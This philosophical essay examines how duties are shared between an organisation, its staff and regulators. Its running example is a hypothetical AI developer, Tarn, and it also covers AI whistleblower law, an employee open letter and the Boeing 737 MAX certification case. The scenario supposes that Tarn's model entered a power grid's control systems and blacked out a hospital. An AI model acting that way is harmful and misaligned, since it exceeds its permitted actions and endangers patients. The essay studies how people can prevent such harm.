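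Ludwig called Copp's argument clever and novel in his reply, *The argument from normative autonomy for collective agents* (2007). Anyone who shares Ludwig's view that organisations act only through individuals can say that the example overlooks Tarn's managers, who should have arranged for someone else to be on call. If they could have done so, they are at fault and there is no need to blame Tarn separately. If nobody could reasonably have been expected to plan for two emergencies in one night, it was bad luck that the run continued. "Tarn ought to have halted it" would then mean only that it would have been better if the run had stopped.

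This is a good reply to the example of the two emergencies, but it is less convincing about Tarn's safety committee. Ruth, Dev and Karin may each judge the evidence reasonably and vote honestly, and their votes can still combine into a bad decision. One could blame whoever chose the voting procedure, but that person may never have heard of the problem.

Copp defended his view against Ludwig and Miller in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis* (2012). Botting also defends Copp's position in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis* (2011), but describes the autonomy it gives groups as fairly weak. He thinks one can accept the position without giving up methodological individualism or common intuitions about individual responsibility. So even if Copp is right, his argument may give Tarn less independence than Pettit wants.

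### Asking more of individuals

A sceptic can also deny that there is a deficit. On this view, the blame owed to individuals seems too small because we ask too little of them, and philosophers then invent an extra agent to take the rest. The engineer shouldn't have assumed that someone would read her report, and the person who wrote the policy should have imagined using it in an emergency. People who build dangerous systems ought to be more careful than people who build calendars, and by that standard Tarn's staff were more than slightly careless. If we blame them accordingly, there may be no blame left over for Tarn.

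This reply explains many cases in which blame seems to vanish inside a large organisation, and it is a useful warning against excusing people too quickly. But it can become ad hoc itself. If we raise the standard of care whenever the blame falls short, and stop as soon as it adds up, our only reason for the standard is that it produces the amount of blame we wanted. The standard needs independent support, such as evidence of what careful engineers already do in other dangerous industries. With such support, the higher standard will close some gaps in blame and leave others open. For example, a junior engineer whose manager has told her that the safeguards are fine may have done everything one could fairly ask.

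The deficit argument also assumes that blame has to match the harm. This isn't obvious, since nobody deserves blame when lightning blacks out a hospital. People who have suffered a loss may want someone to blame even when several small mistakes combined in a way that nobody could have foreseen. *Responsibility Gaps* notes that a deficit can also make it hard for them to get compensation, an apology or an explanation. But a law can require Tarn to pay for the damage without implying that it deserves blame.

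Even if there is a deficit, the argument doesn't establish who should fill it. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a similar gap for machines that learn, whose makers may be unable to predict what they will do. If a shortage of human blame were enough to show that something else was to blame, we could equally conclude that Tarn's model was to blame for the blackout. Most people would first want to know whether the model is capable of moral judgement, and they should ask the same about Tarn. A deficit therefore gives us a reason to look for another agent, as the odd orbit of Uranus gave astronomers a reason to look for another planet, but it doesn't show that we will find one.

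### Firms in economics and states in diplomacy

List replies that we have good reasons, unrelated to blame, to believe in group agents. An economist predicting how a fuel tax will affect air fares can treat each airline as a single agent that wants to make a profit, without asking what its pilots and accountants believe. A scholar of international relations may explain an arms race by saying that each state wants security and fears the other. List thinks we would lose some of these explanations if we could talk only about individuals. This is an *indispensability argument*, meaning an argument for believing in whatever our best explanations require.

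Spiegel thinks that List and Pettit take an ordinary way of speaking too literally and then support it with logic. People say that Russia is the aggressor in a war, but she thinks that many individuals are really coordinating to wage it. She sketches a model with no agent beyond the individuals, in which a rule such as majority voting turns their intentions into a single joint one. For example, if some hunters want to catch hares and others antelopes, and they can't do both, a vote can determine what they jointly intend.

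She prefers it because she accepts scientific realism, which she describes as the view that we should believe in whatever our best empirical theories describe. List's argument relies on much the same principle. So they can agree about when to believe in something, but they disagree about whether the best theories of companies and states have to include group agents. Tomasello's account of how hunters came to cooperate can't settle this, because it wasn't designed to predict what a company with four thousand employees will do about a new tax. To apply Spiegel's model to such a company, one would have to know what a great many people intend and exactly how the company combines their intentions.

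She could reply that ignorance of the details makes it convenient to posit group agents but doesn't show that they exist. Social scientists do sometimes look inside organisations. Some economists treat a firm as a set of contracts between managers, workers and shareholders, for example to explain why executives take risks that hurt shareholders. Some scholars explain a state's foreign policy by rivalry between its ministries. If theories of this kind could explain everything that the simpler ones do, List's argument would fail.

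It seems more likely that each kind of theory works for different organisations. One would expect an organisation to behave more like a single agent when its procedures align its members' decisions. The simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues fits this, since treating a country as one agent gave good predictions only under some voting methods. It also shows that the hypothesis of a group agent can fail a test, so the hypothesis is more than a label for whatever the members do.

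This supports the existence of group agents, but not yet of group duties. The airline in the economist's model wants only profit, and nothing in the model implies that it can tell right from wrong. Defenders of organisational duties don't need a special rule that companies have duties, which would revive the charge of being ad hoc, because List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility apply to any agent. If Tarn faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options and can act on its judgement, the principles that give a person in that position a duty give Tarn one too. An investigator can check Tarn's procedures before anything has gone wrong.

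The idea that organisations bear duties is therefore easier to defend against the charge of being ad hoc than the idea of a primitive we-intention, and it doesn't depend on we-intentions being primitive. But the defence has to be made case by case. It is ad hoc to start talking about a company's duty only after a disaster, because there aren't enough individuals to blame. If Tarn's committee meets every week and its decisions regularly stop dangerous runs, there is independent evidence that Tarn can judge and act. If the committee exists only on paper and the chief executive decides everything, talk of Tarn's duty may just be a polite way of referring to the chief executive's duty.

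## What an organisation's duty asks of its staff

Suppose Tarn has a duty to halt a run, and it has a safety committee that meets every week and whose decisions normally stop runs. Each of Tarn's four thousand employees could still say "Yes, Tarn must stop" and go back to work. In *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, Collins asks what an organisation's duty requires its members to do.

Collins argues that an organisation's duty can require its staff to do more than their jobs. If her university has a moral duty to sell its fossil fuel investments, she plausibly ought to use her position to push for the sale, even though nothing in her contract relates to it. Job descriptions also give the least guidance to the people with the most power, since "be Prime Minister" leaves almost everything open.

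But members don't have to do, as members, whatever would help. Suppose the university will sell only if a rival does, and Collins can win over the rival's vice-chancellor by promising to sabotage her own university's student ratings. She might even have a duty to do that, but it wouldn't be a duty she has as a member, because she would be betraying her role as a teacher. A neighbour with no connection to either university might be just as well placed to persuade the rival. Collins concludes that members must use their roles to help the organisation do what it owes. At Tarn, this comes to two requirements:

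1. Each member must use his or her role, as appropriate, to get Tarn to assign jobs that would be enough to halt the run.
2. Once Tarn has assigned those jobs, each member must use his or her role, as appropriate, to see that the run stops.

The jobs are "enough" if the run would stop in most of the likely scenarios, provided enough people did their part. For an accountant, "as appropriate" may mean only checking that she doesn't need to do anything.

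Tarn's original policy gave nobody the job of halting a run. Collins considers a similar case, in which the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ought to work in Syria but has no procedures for doing so. She thinks that the charity's duty becomes a duty to create the missing roles, and that its members must put this on the agenda. By the same reasoning, anyone at Tarn who noticed the gap should have raised it, even if policy wasn't part of their job.

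### Is Tarn's duty just all of theirs added together?

On Collins's view, Tarn's own duty isn't superfluous even if its members' duties are this broad, because an organisation can reliably get its members to perform their roles in a coordinated way, which the members can't do individually or in aggregate. Ines can stop the training job tonight and Omar can disable the restart, but only Tarn can reliably ensure that two people will be there to do this next year, when Ines and Omar may have left.

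An individualist could reply that managers arrange this by writing rotas. But a rota works because people treat it as Tarn's instruction rather than one manager's wish, and it stays in force when the manager leaves. Collins's argument is convincing for a company with established procedures, but weaker for a firm of five people where one phones the others whenever something needs doing.

Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, argues that the individual duties exist because of the collective one. In his example, a student climate society ought to organise a protest, so Aisha, a member, has to get the permits, but her mother does not. In the engineers' case, disabling the restart achieves nothing unless somebody also stops the job. If we judged each engineer's action only by what it would achieve alone, we might conclude that neither had to act. This is a good reason to explain their individual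 duties by the collective one, but it doesn't show that the collective duty must belong to a group agent. Schulz leaves that question open.

### If Tarn fails, has somebody failed?

Collins thinks so. This puts her at odds with Pettit and others, who hold that a group can be to blame when none of its members is. She describes three ways in which members' failures can lead to the organisation's:

- Members may neglect their duties or deliberately ignore them.
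- The people who set up the organisation may have failed to guard against this, for instance by not providing back-up roles.
- A member may act on a belief that is reasonable but false. An executive may hold back because she wrongly but reasonably expects that her colleagues won't do their part. Collins counts this as a failure without blame.

Collins's view conflicts less with Pettit's than it seems to, because members can fail in a duty without being to blame. If Ruth, Dev and Karin voted honestly on misleading evidence, some of them may have failed in a duty even though only Tarn deserves blame. Like Copp, Collins also allows that something more important may outweigh a member's duty, as the two family emergencies did for Ines and Omar.

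Failures that nobody could have prevented are harder for Collins to explain, and she grants that we can't expect founders to prepare for every circumstance. Schulz, who agrees with her conclusion, says that if the members' situation made it impossible for the group to do something, the group had no duty to do it. He also argues that there can be no counterexamples, because a duty has to guide whoever must act to fulfil it, and only individuals can act on guidance directly. Every collective duty would therefore come with individual duties that would fulfil it. Someone who thinks a duty can also be a standard that we sometimes had no way of meeting will reject his premise about guidance.

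Defenders of this view can answer any proposed counterexample by saying that somebody failed or that there was no duty, which makes the view suspiciously hard to refute. It is still a good rule for investigators, who should keep looking for the person who created the gap, as long as they remember that this person may have left the organisation years ago and may not deserve blame.

### Who has to do how much?

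Schulz considers this argument: humanity has a duty to limit global warming to 2°C, I am a human, so I have a duty to limit global warming to 2°C. The argument is invalid because what is true of a group may not be true of each member. The set of even numbers has infinitely many members, but it doesn't follow that the number 4 does. If ten party guests together have a claim to a whole birthday cake, it doesn't follow that Fernando, who is one of them, has a claim to a tenth. That conclusion needs the further premise that the guests should share the cake equally.

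Schulz calls an added premise of this kind a distributive scheme. He argues that a duty to "see to it" that the group does what it should does not solve the problem, because each person still has to work out what to contribute. Collins's phrase "as appropriate" leaves the same question open.

Suppose three people at Tarn know the test results on Monday. Vera is the executive in charge of training, Ines ran the tests, and Pavel is a researcher who joined three weeks ago. At least four principles could divide the work between them:

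| | Vera, executive | Ines, test engineer | Pavel, new researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capacity:** who can do most? | Can order a halt and put engineers on call | Can explain the results and stop the job | Can ask whether anyone has acted |
| **Role:** whose job is it? | Supervises training, but no rule mentions halting | Reports test results | Has no task connected with the run |
| **Fault:** who caused the problem? | Approved a policy with a gap in it | Didn't check that anyone had read her report | Did nothing wrong |
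| **Benefit:** who gains from the run? | Gets a large bonus if the model launches on time | Gets a small bonus | Owns shares that he received on joining |

The principles can conflict. If Pavel's shares are worth more than Ines's bonus, he owes more than she does under the benefit principle, even though he doesn't know how to stop a training job. When a dangerous run has to stop tonight, capacity should matter most. Role should come next, because people rely on one another to do their jobs. Fault and benefit are better principles for deciding afterwards who bears the costs, for example by giving up a bonus.

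Under this ordering, Vera must order the halt and find engineers to carry it out. Ines must make sure that Vera has understood the results, and go to the committee if Vera ignores them. Pavel should ask whether somebody is dealing with the problem, and if he gets a credible answer he can go home. Tarn could have settled most of this in advance by assigning the jobs, so that nobody had to weigh four principles at midnight.

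In *Group Duties*, a review of a later book by Collins, Gendreau (2020) asks how much members have to know about their organisation's procedure. Collins requires them to be committed to it, at least in the sense that they could leave if they wanted to. Gendreau imagines a leader who sincerely tries to serve the group but decides by rolling dice, and a member who would leave if she knew. Pavel may likewise have joined because he admired Tarn's safety policy, without knowing that executives could overrule the committee. This might weaken the duties he has as a member of Tarn, but his duty not to help endanger a hospital doesn't come from his membership.

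### After losing the vote

Suppose the committee votes directly on whether to halt, and Ruth loses by two votes to one. If the evidence is unclear, she should probably accept the result. Tarn couldn't act consistently if members obstructed every decision they disliked, and Ruth would want Dev to cooperate if the committee voted to halt against his wishes. But a majority can't cancel what Tarn owes to people outside the company. If the evidence clearly shows that the run is dangerous, Ruth still has a duty to help Tarn stop it.

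Objecting fits Collins's account best, because it puts reasons into the decision procedure. Ruth can ask for separate votes on the danger and the safeguards, or take the matter to the board. If Vera orders an engineer to restart a halted run, the engineer can refuse. Refusing keeps the engineer from taking part, but it won't achieve much if a colleague restarts the run instead, so she should also tell somebody why she refused.

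Disclosure outside the company is harder to justify, since colleagues rely on confidentiality and the test results could help an attacker. These are reasons to go to a regulator before a newspaper, but not to try every internal channel first if the danger is imminent or the person who controls the channel wants the run to continue.

If Ruth resigns, she gives up the role through which she could have helped, and the committee loses its one vote to halt. Resigning makes more sense if she has no influence left or if leaving allows her to speak. Even then, speaking can put her money at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed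 down after media coverage. Few people would say that employees are morally *required* to risk that much whenever they are worried. Legal protection therefore affects what employees are obliged to do, because silence is harder to excuse when speaking is less risky.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might make capabilities grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

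*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the total had reached 1,224 by the next day. He also quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's and DeepMind's. The small percentages don't show that the rest disagreed, since many may not have known about the letter in time.

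Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the letter's signatories, and both companies endorsed it, so it was hardly an act of dissent. Signing it was closer to what Collins says members should do when the roles they need don't exist, except that here the missing arrangements would have to cover many companies and governments.

Signing discharges some people's duty more fully than others'. A junior researcher may have few better ways to help, whereas a chief executive can also change what his own company does. A developer still has a duty to halt a run that is dangerous regardless of what its rivals do, even if, as the signatories wrote, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

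Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the letter's wording was too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi replied that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Both have a point, but people with inside knowledge can sign a cautious joint statement and still describe the danger plainly under their own names, as Leo Gao of OpenAI did when he wrote of a "deadly race".

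### What the law protects

In June 2024, The Hill reported on an open letter from 13 current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns except to the companies that might be ignoring them. Sayidali and colleagues add that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal conduct and the risks the employees were concerned about weren't yet illegal.

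California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly fills this gap. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer of the largest models may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a "catastrophic risk".
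- The developer has broken the state's new rules on AI transparency.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If the only harm Ines foresees is a blackout that would kill 40 patients and do $500 million of damage, her warning doesn't meet the threshold. Her warning may also fail to qualify if she expects criminals to supervise the model closely.

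Ines has another option if Tarn's annual revenue is over $500 million. A developer of that size must follow the safety framework it publishes. If Tarn promised in its framework to halt dangerous runs, Ines can report that it broke that promise, and she doesn't have to prove how many people might die. Tarn could rewrite the framework, but it would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

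Ines is a covered employee because her job is to assess the relevant risks. Pavel probably isn't, although California's general whistleblower law still protects him if he reports a violation. A contractor who helped to score the tests has less protection because, according to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises these exclusions and argues that people should be able to report safety problems whatever their role. That argument fits Collins's account, on which anyone in the organisation may have to act.

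If Tarn dismisses Ines and she sues, she only has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. Tarn must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly, excluding any director accused in a report. These rules make disclosure safer, but the statute doesn't oblige employees to disclose anything, so whether Ines *ought* to report Tarn remains a moral question.

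Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that protects employees who raise AI safety concerns, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, without California's threshold of 50 casualties, and would also cover contractors. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026).

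### Hiding behind the company

Many people distrust talk of organisations' duties because it gives individuals an excuse. Vera can say that halting the run was Tarn's job, and Tarn can contradict her only through staff like her.

Vera's duty to order a halt exists partly because Tarn has a duty to halt, so Tarn's duty adds to what she has to do. Her excuse assumes that whatever Tarn has to do, she doesn't. Compensation does work that way, because if Tarn pays the hospital for its losses in full, the hospital can't collect the same money again from Vera. But her duty to order a halt doesn't. And if Collins is right that an organisation never fails without some member failing, Tarn's failure is a reason to ask whether Vera failed too.

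Blaming an individual can also hide an organisation's failure. If Tarn dismisses Ines for not checking that anyone had read her report, the problem may look solved, and Tarn could then keep a policy that gives nobody the job of halting a run.

The worry is more serious as a point about behaviour. Even if Tarn's duty adds to its staff's own duties in theory, Vera, Ines and Pavel may each feel less pressure to act when they hear that "Tarn" must do something. Tarn can reduce this danger by writing down who must halt a run and who takes over if that person doesn't. Vera would then find it much harder to say that she thought somebody else was dealing with it.

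## Whether developer, staff and regulator can form one agent

Vera could also expect the regulator to stop the run, since it had the same test results as she did and legal powers that nobody at Tarn has. Its officials may in turn have assumed that a company with a safety committee would halt a dangerous run without being told. If the run continued because each side was waiting for the other, one might say that Tarn, its staff and the regulator *together* owed the public protection. This is literally true only if the three make up one agent or a group can owe something without being an agent.

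### Combinations, coalitions and collectives

In her book *Group Duties* (2019), Collins sorts groups into three kinds, which Gendreau sets out in her review:

- A combination has neither a common goal nor a common way of making decisions. The people walking down a street at a given moment are a combination.
- A coalition has a common goal, and its members know that they share it, but it has no common procedure. One example is everyone in the world who wants to reduce greenhouse gas emissions.
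- A collective has a decision-making procedure that can take account of moral considerations. States are collectives, and so are friends who talk until they agree on where to spend the weekend.

Collins holds that only collectives can have duties. In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Björnsson gives three conditions for members to be united under a procedure. The members must be at least tacitly committed to following it, it must be distinct from any member's way of making personal decisions, and carrying out its results must require action by the members.

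The regulator is a collective, and so is Tarn as long as its committee works. Most of Tarn's staff are members of the Tarn collective and have no separate procedure for making decisions, unless they have formed a union. The developer, staff and regulator are therefore an odd group of two collectives and the members of one of them.

Whether the trio is a coalition depends on how broadly one describes the goal. None of the three wants a hospital to lose power. But Tarn also wants to launch before its rival, and the regulator may suspect that Tarn would risk a blackout to do so. If the regulator does suspect this, the goal isn't commonly known to be shared, and the trio is only a combination. Collins thinks that members of a coalition should act on the presumption that the others will do their part, so officials who wrongly take Tarn for a coalition partner may leave it to make checks that they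 should make themselves.

### Able to act, but not obliged to

Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that a group without a procedure can still be able to produce an outcome. It has this ability if each member can do their part in a pattern of behaviour across the group, and the pattern would robustly secure the outcome. Fifty philosophers throwing darts are not together able to hit fifty bull's-eyes, because although they might do it once by luck, at least one of them would miss in most similar situations.

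By this test, the trio can do things that none of its parties can do alone. Suppose the model got into the grid's control systems through a previously unknown flaw. Tarn's engineers understand how the attack works, its managers can authorise them to share the details, and the regulator can get the grid companies to make the repair. The repair therefore takes all three, although Tarn can halt the run without the regulator.

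Collins denies that such an ability brings a duty with it. A group that isn't an agent can't make decisions, she argues, and only something that can make decisions can have an obligation. She defends the first premise by going through the ways in which such a group might seem to decide:

1. Each member might make the same decision. Tarn, the engineers and the regulator might all resolve to get the grid repaired. But that makes three decisions, each under the control of whoever made it. One could say that a majority is enough for a group decision, but only a rule could make it enough, and having such a rule would already give the group a procedure.
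2. Some members might persuade the others. A person who has been persuaded still makes up her own mind.
3. The members might exchange conditional commitments. Tarn's managers say "we'll share the details if you'll order the repair", and the regulator answers "then we will". Velleman thinks that people who do this settle together what each of them will do.

Against the third suggestion, she imagines a driver who decides to turn left if the car in front does. Both drivers' decisions cause the turn, but they haven't made a decision as a pair. The example is a little unfair to Velleman, who requires the commitments to be public and one to be made in response to the other. She replies that even then there is only a series of messages, which helps cause what each party does but isn't itself a decision.

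Collins supports the second premise by arguing that the purpose of obligations is to guide action by prompting decisions. People make demands on adults and companies, but not on infants or volcanoes. She does not think that infants have obligations but are excused from them all, because someone who is excused normally still owes something, such as an apology or compensation, and an infant owes neither.

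Her newer argument is aimed at very large groups. If a giant loudspeaker told humanity to halt climate change, no listener could simply decide to do it. She leaves open whether the members of small groups can hold obligations jointly, and the trio is hard to classify as small or large because it consists of three parties but thousands of people. Vera and the head of the regulator can telephone each other, so they could act on the instruction "Repair the grid", but an accountant at Tarn could not. The argument therefore doesn't settle what the trio can owe, although the scheme in her book does.

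### A separate regulator, embedded evaluators or a joint board

The trio could become an agent if somebody gave it a procedure. The three arrangements below differ in who decides whether Tarn may release a model:

| | Who decides on release | What the others can do | One agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator at arm's length** | Tarn | The regulator can forbid a release or punish Tarn for it | No |
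| **Evaluators inside the firm, without a veto** | Tarn | The evaluators can run tests, object and report | No |
| **Joint board with a binding vote** | The board | Tarn and the regulator carry out its decision | Yes, for releases |

When the regulator works at arm's length, its orders bind Tarn, but this doesn't give the two a common procedure, because obeying somebody isn't the same as deciding with them. Drivers who stop when a police officer raises her hand don't form an agent with her. Tarn can also challenge an order in court, which would make little sense if the order were its own decision.

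In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Such evaluators give a firm information for its decisions, but they aren't committed to following those decisions and don't carry them out. Much of their value comes from this independence. If evaluators stayed at Tarn for years and began to share in its decisions and defend them, they would become members of Tarn. That would make Tarn slightly larger, but it wouldn't make Tarn and the regulator one agent.

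Suppose a law creates a joint board of seven, with three members chosen by Tarn's directors, two elected by its staff and two sent by the regulator. No model may leave the company without four votes. Everybody accepts the result, Tarn's engineers act on it and the regulator enforces it. This arrangement meets the conditions for being united under a procedure. But to be an agent, the board, like Tarn's safety committee, would also have to keep its decisions consistent over time. Collins borrows a similar standard from the philosopher Carol Rovane, under which a group is an agent only if there is a commitment to making its beliefs and preferences fit together.

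The new agent may be the board or the whole trio acting through it. The difference matters little here, since either could owe the public a careful decision about each release. But the board has no say over training, so the duty to halt a dangerous run stays with Tarn.

### When the regulator has a vote

Suppose the board votes by four to three to release a model, with both of the regulator's members against, and six weeks later the model cuts off a hospital's electricity. The regulator ought to investigate, but it had agreed to abide by the board's decisions, and it enforced this one. If its members had voted for the release, it would also have its own reputation to protect. The commitment that makes the three parties one agent also makes it hard for one of them to hold that agent to account. The staff's representatives have a similar problem, because an engineer who voted for a release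 will find it awkward to complain about it.

Agents can hold themselves to account up to a point. People admit their mistakes, and companies sometimes investigate their own accidents honestly. But the hospital would have good reason to want an investigator who had no part in the decision. A veto would stop the others from outvoting the regulator, but it would then have consented to every release, so it would have even more to defend.

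An independent regulator has a milder form of the same problem if it has to approve each model, because it will be reluctant to find that it approved a dangerous one. A joint board makes this worse because the officials also take part in the bargaining and come to see the firm's difficulties from the inside. A joint board therefore needs an outside supervisor as much as Tarn did. The obvious remedy is to keep officials who sit on the board from inspecting its decisions, and to let a body without a vote question all of them.

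### Boeing's delegates

In the Boeing 737 MAX case, a regulator lost much of its outside view without any joint board. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, delegate part of that work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing paid these delegates, but they were supposed to represent the FAA when they checked whether a design met the agency's rules. Two MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software known as MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

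An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates. In September 2020, the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the conflict of interest inherent in the system and documented several cases of delegates not giving the FAA important information. In 2013, for example, a delegate went along with a plan not to present MCAS as a new function. Presenting it as new might have meant more certification work and pilot training. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of the delegates who answered had perceived undue pressure.

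Boeing and the FAA never became one agent in Collins's sense, because they had no common procedure whose results both had agreed to follow. They did share engineers, but Boeing paid and promoted them. The FAA relied on these engineers for much of its knowledge, so an engineer could know something important about MCAS without the FAA ever learning it.

The case doesn't show that delegation always fails. The FAA had used delegates for decades while flying became much safer, and the House committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own specialists at Boeing's urging. Unlike Boeing's delegates, evaluators embedded at an AI developer would have no power to approve anything. But it would still matter who chooses and pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can report to an outside body without asking the firm.

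### Bystanders who could have stopped an attack

Some philosophers reject Collins's starting point and think a group with no procedure can fail in a duty. In 1970 Virginia Held described several bystanders who watch one person beat another to death. Two or more of them could very probably have overpowered the attacker without serious injury to themselves. Held would blame the "random collection" of bystanders for failing to act as a group.

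Schwenkenbecher treats the bystanders like her five strangers at the car accident. They held a joint duty, and each of them, not the group, is guilty of failing to join in. People can hold such a duty only if they can act jointly, meaning they can form a common goal and have reason to believe the others will contribute. She thinks this rules out a joint duty of all humanity to end poverty. Tarn, its engineers and the regulator satisfy the condition much more easily, because their leading figures know one another and can meet within the hour. If her account extends to organisations, the three could jointly owe it to the public to repair the grid, but not to halt the run, which Tarn can do without the regulator.

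In *Collective Obligations*, Wringe holds that groups themselves have obligations, and that these can explain the obligations of individuals. According to Schwenkenbecher, he has also argued that an obligation can fall on those who must ensure that someone else discharges it. In his example, children in a theatre ought to be quiet, but their parents have to ensure that they are. She replies that nobody can have a duty that *someone else* do something, and that the parents can only have duties to teach and remind the children.

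Her reply helps clarify the duties of regulators, whom people often describe as responsible for making companies comply. The regulator can have a duty to read the results, order a halt and check whether Tarn has obeyed, but it can't have a duty that Tarn halts the run. If the regulator does all this promptly and Tarn defies it, only Tarn has failed.

### Can strangers on a beach decide?

In her book, Collins argued that a duty-bearer must be able to fulfil a duty for the right reasons, and that this takes a decision. Björnsson disputes this link between duties and decisions. He imagines Fara, who is destitute but never considers keeping a wallet that a stranger has left on the seat beside her. She seems to have fulfilled her duty not to steal without deciding anything. One could stretch the word "decision" to cover her case, but then it might also cover strangers on a beach who save a swimmer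 without ever adopting a procedure. One sets off into the water, others follow, and each coordinates with the people nearby until they form a human chain.

He adds that having a procedure doesn't make a group quicker or more reliable. Some parliamentary procedures take years, while the strangers needed only minutes.

Collins has an answer to each example. If Fara deserves moral praise, it is because she made earlier decisions about what sort of person to be. Without such decisions, we may admire her but shouldn't praise her. Collins also requires only that a duty-bearer can make decisions based on *some* duty, not that it does so every time. The strangers on the beach produced an outcome, but that can happen without a decision. A decision has to fit the other beliefs and aims of whoever makes it and govern what they do next, and the human chain has no beliefs or aims of its own.

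This is a good account of what a decision is, but it doesn't show that a group must be able to make decisions to have a duty. On Björnsson's alternative account, a group ought to do something if doing it is morally important and the members would ensure it, in a normal way, if they cared as much as morality can demand of them. For example, the passengers on a small ferry could capsize it by all moving to one side at once. They have a duty not to, even though they are sitting quietly and have nothing to coordinate.

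On this view, the trio in the Tarn case ought to get the grid repaired if that would happen once managers, engineers and officials cared as they should. This captures what seems wrong when each party waits for the others, but it gives none of them a task. He also allows that basic duties may belong only to properly unified agents, with the duties of loose groups derived from them. Collins could accept much of this and say that the derived duty only summarises what the individuals owe.

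Another critic, Olle Blomberg, thinks that a group can have a duty if its members can ask "What should we do?". In a case he takes from Collins's book, Ben and Laura see a drowning man and can't communicate with each other. The man has the best chance if both perform rescue actions. The second-best plan is an emergency call, which also needs both, since one has the phone and the other knows the number. If each follows a different plan, he drowns. Both should attempt the rescue but, as in the Hi-Lo game, neither can work this out by asking only "What should *I* do?". Blomberg concludes that Ben and Laura have a duty together, and that each needs it to work out his or her own part.

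Collins replies that she could think about what her dog ought to do, from the dog's point of view, without the dog having any duty. She also thinks Ben and Laura can manage without "we", provided each presumes that the other knows the best plan and will do their part. Blomberg asks why either should presume this, since Laura has reason to choose the rescue only if she expects Ben to. He seems to be right. But even if Ben and Laura have to think as a "we", it doesn't follow that the "we" bears the duty, so the dog example is still a good reply.

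### Responsible without having broken a duty

A group that has no duties may still be responsible for what happened. Niels de Haan, in *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020), rejects the principle that each type of responsibility requires the breach of a duty of the same type, under which a group could be collectively responsible only if it had breached a collective duty. He argues that when people violate individual or shared duties, the result can be a wrong for which only the group is responsible. His two cases are a collective action that can't be reduced to individual actions and a consequence that can't be divided among the people who caused it.

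A blackout could be such a consequence. Suppose an engineer leaves a page out of her report, Tarn sends the report to the regulator a week late, and an official doesn't open it. The grid stays unrepaired, and months later an attacker uses the flaw to black out a hospital. The engineer, Tarn and the official each broke a duty, but nobody can say which part of the blackout each one caused. De Haan's view would allow the hospital to hold all three responsible together without claiming that they had a duty as a group.

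Collins accepts part of this. She doesn't think duty and responsibility match perfectly, and she allows that some attitudes towards a loose group may be justified, though not praise or blame in the full sense. So the disagreement is about how strong a complaint the hospital could make against the three as a group. Before the blackout, however, the hospital needed somebody who could be told to act, and being able to blame the three later would not have met that need.

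### Who has to make the first call?

Collins replaces the supposed duties of loose groups with duties of their members. As Gendreau quotes her, when no other group is better placed to help, each member has "a duty to be responsive to the others", with the aim of either producing the outcome or forming a collective that can. Being responsive means influencing others so that they respond to their own reasons, for instance by shouting to them and pointing at the swimmer.

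Holly Lawford-Smith reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a broken-down car that takes three people to push. If you are there with two friends who refuse to help, "the three of you ought to push" can't mean that you should push alone, because that wouldn't move the car. Some instructions to a group do apply to each member. If a supermarket will give up plastic bags only if no customer complains, each customer should refrain from complaining. But where people have to act together, as in pushing the car or repairing the grid, Lawford-Smith thinks they should become readier to respond to one another, or set up a group that can organise them.

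A duty that depends on what others do is easy to escape. On Schwenkenbecher's account, each person must contribute until she has reason to believe that too few others will, so three people who all announce that they won't help would release one another. She answers that each must first make a reasonable effort to persuade the others. If everybody says only "I will if you will", nobody has to start. Robert Goodin's solution is for each also to say "I will, if you will if I will". Once the regulator has promised to order the repair if Tarn shares the details, this second commitment obliges Tarn to share them without waiting for the regulator to act.

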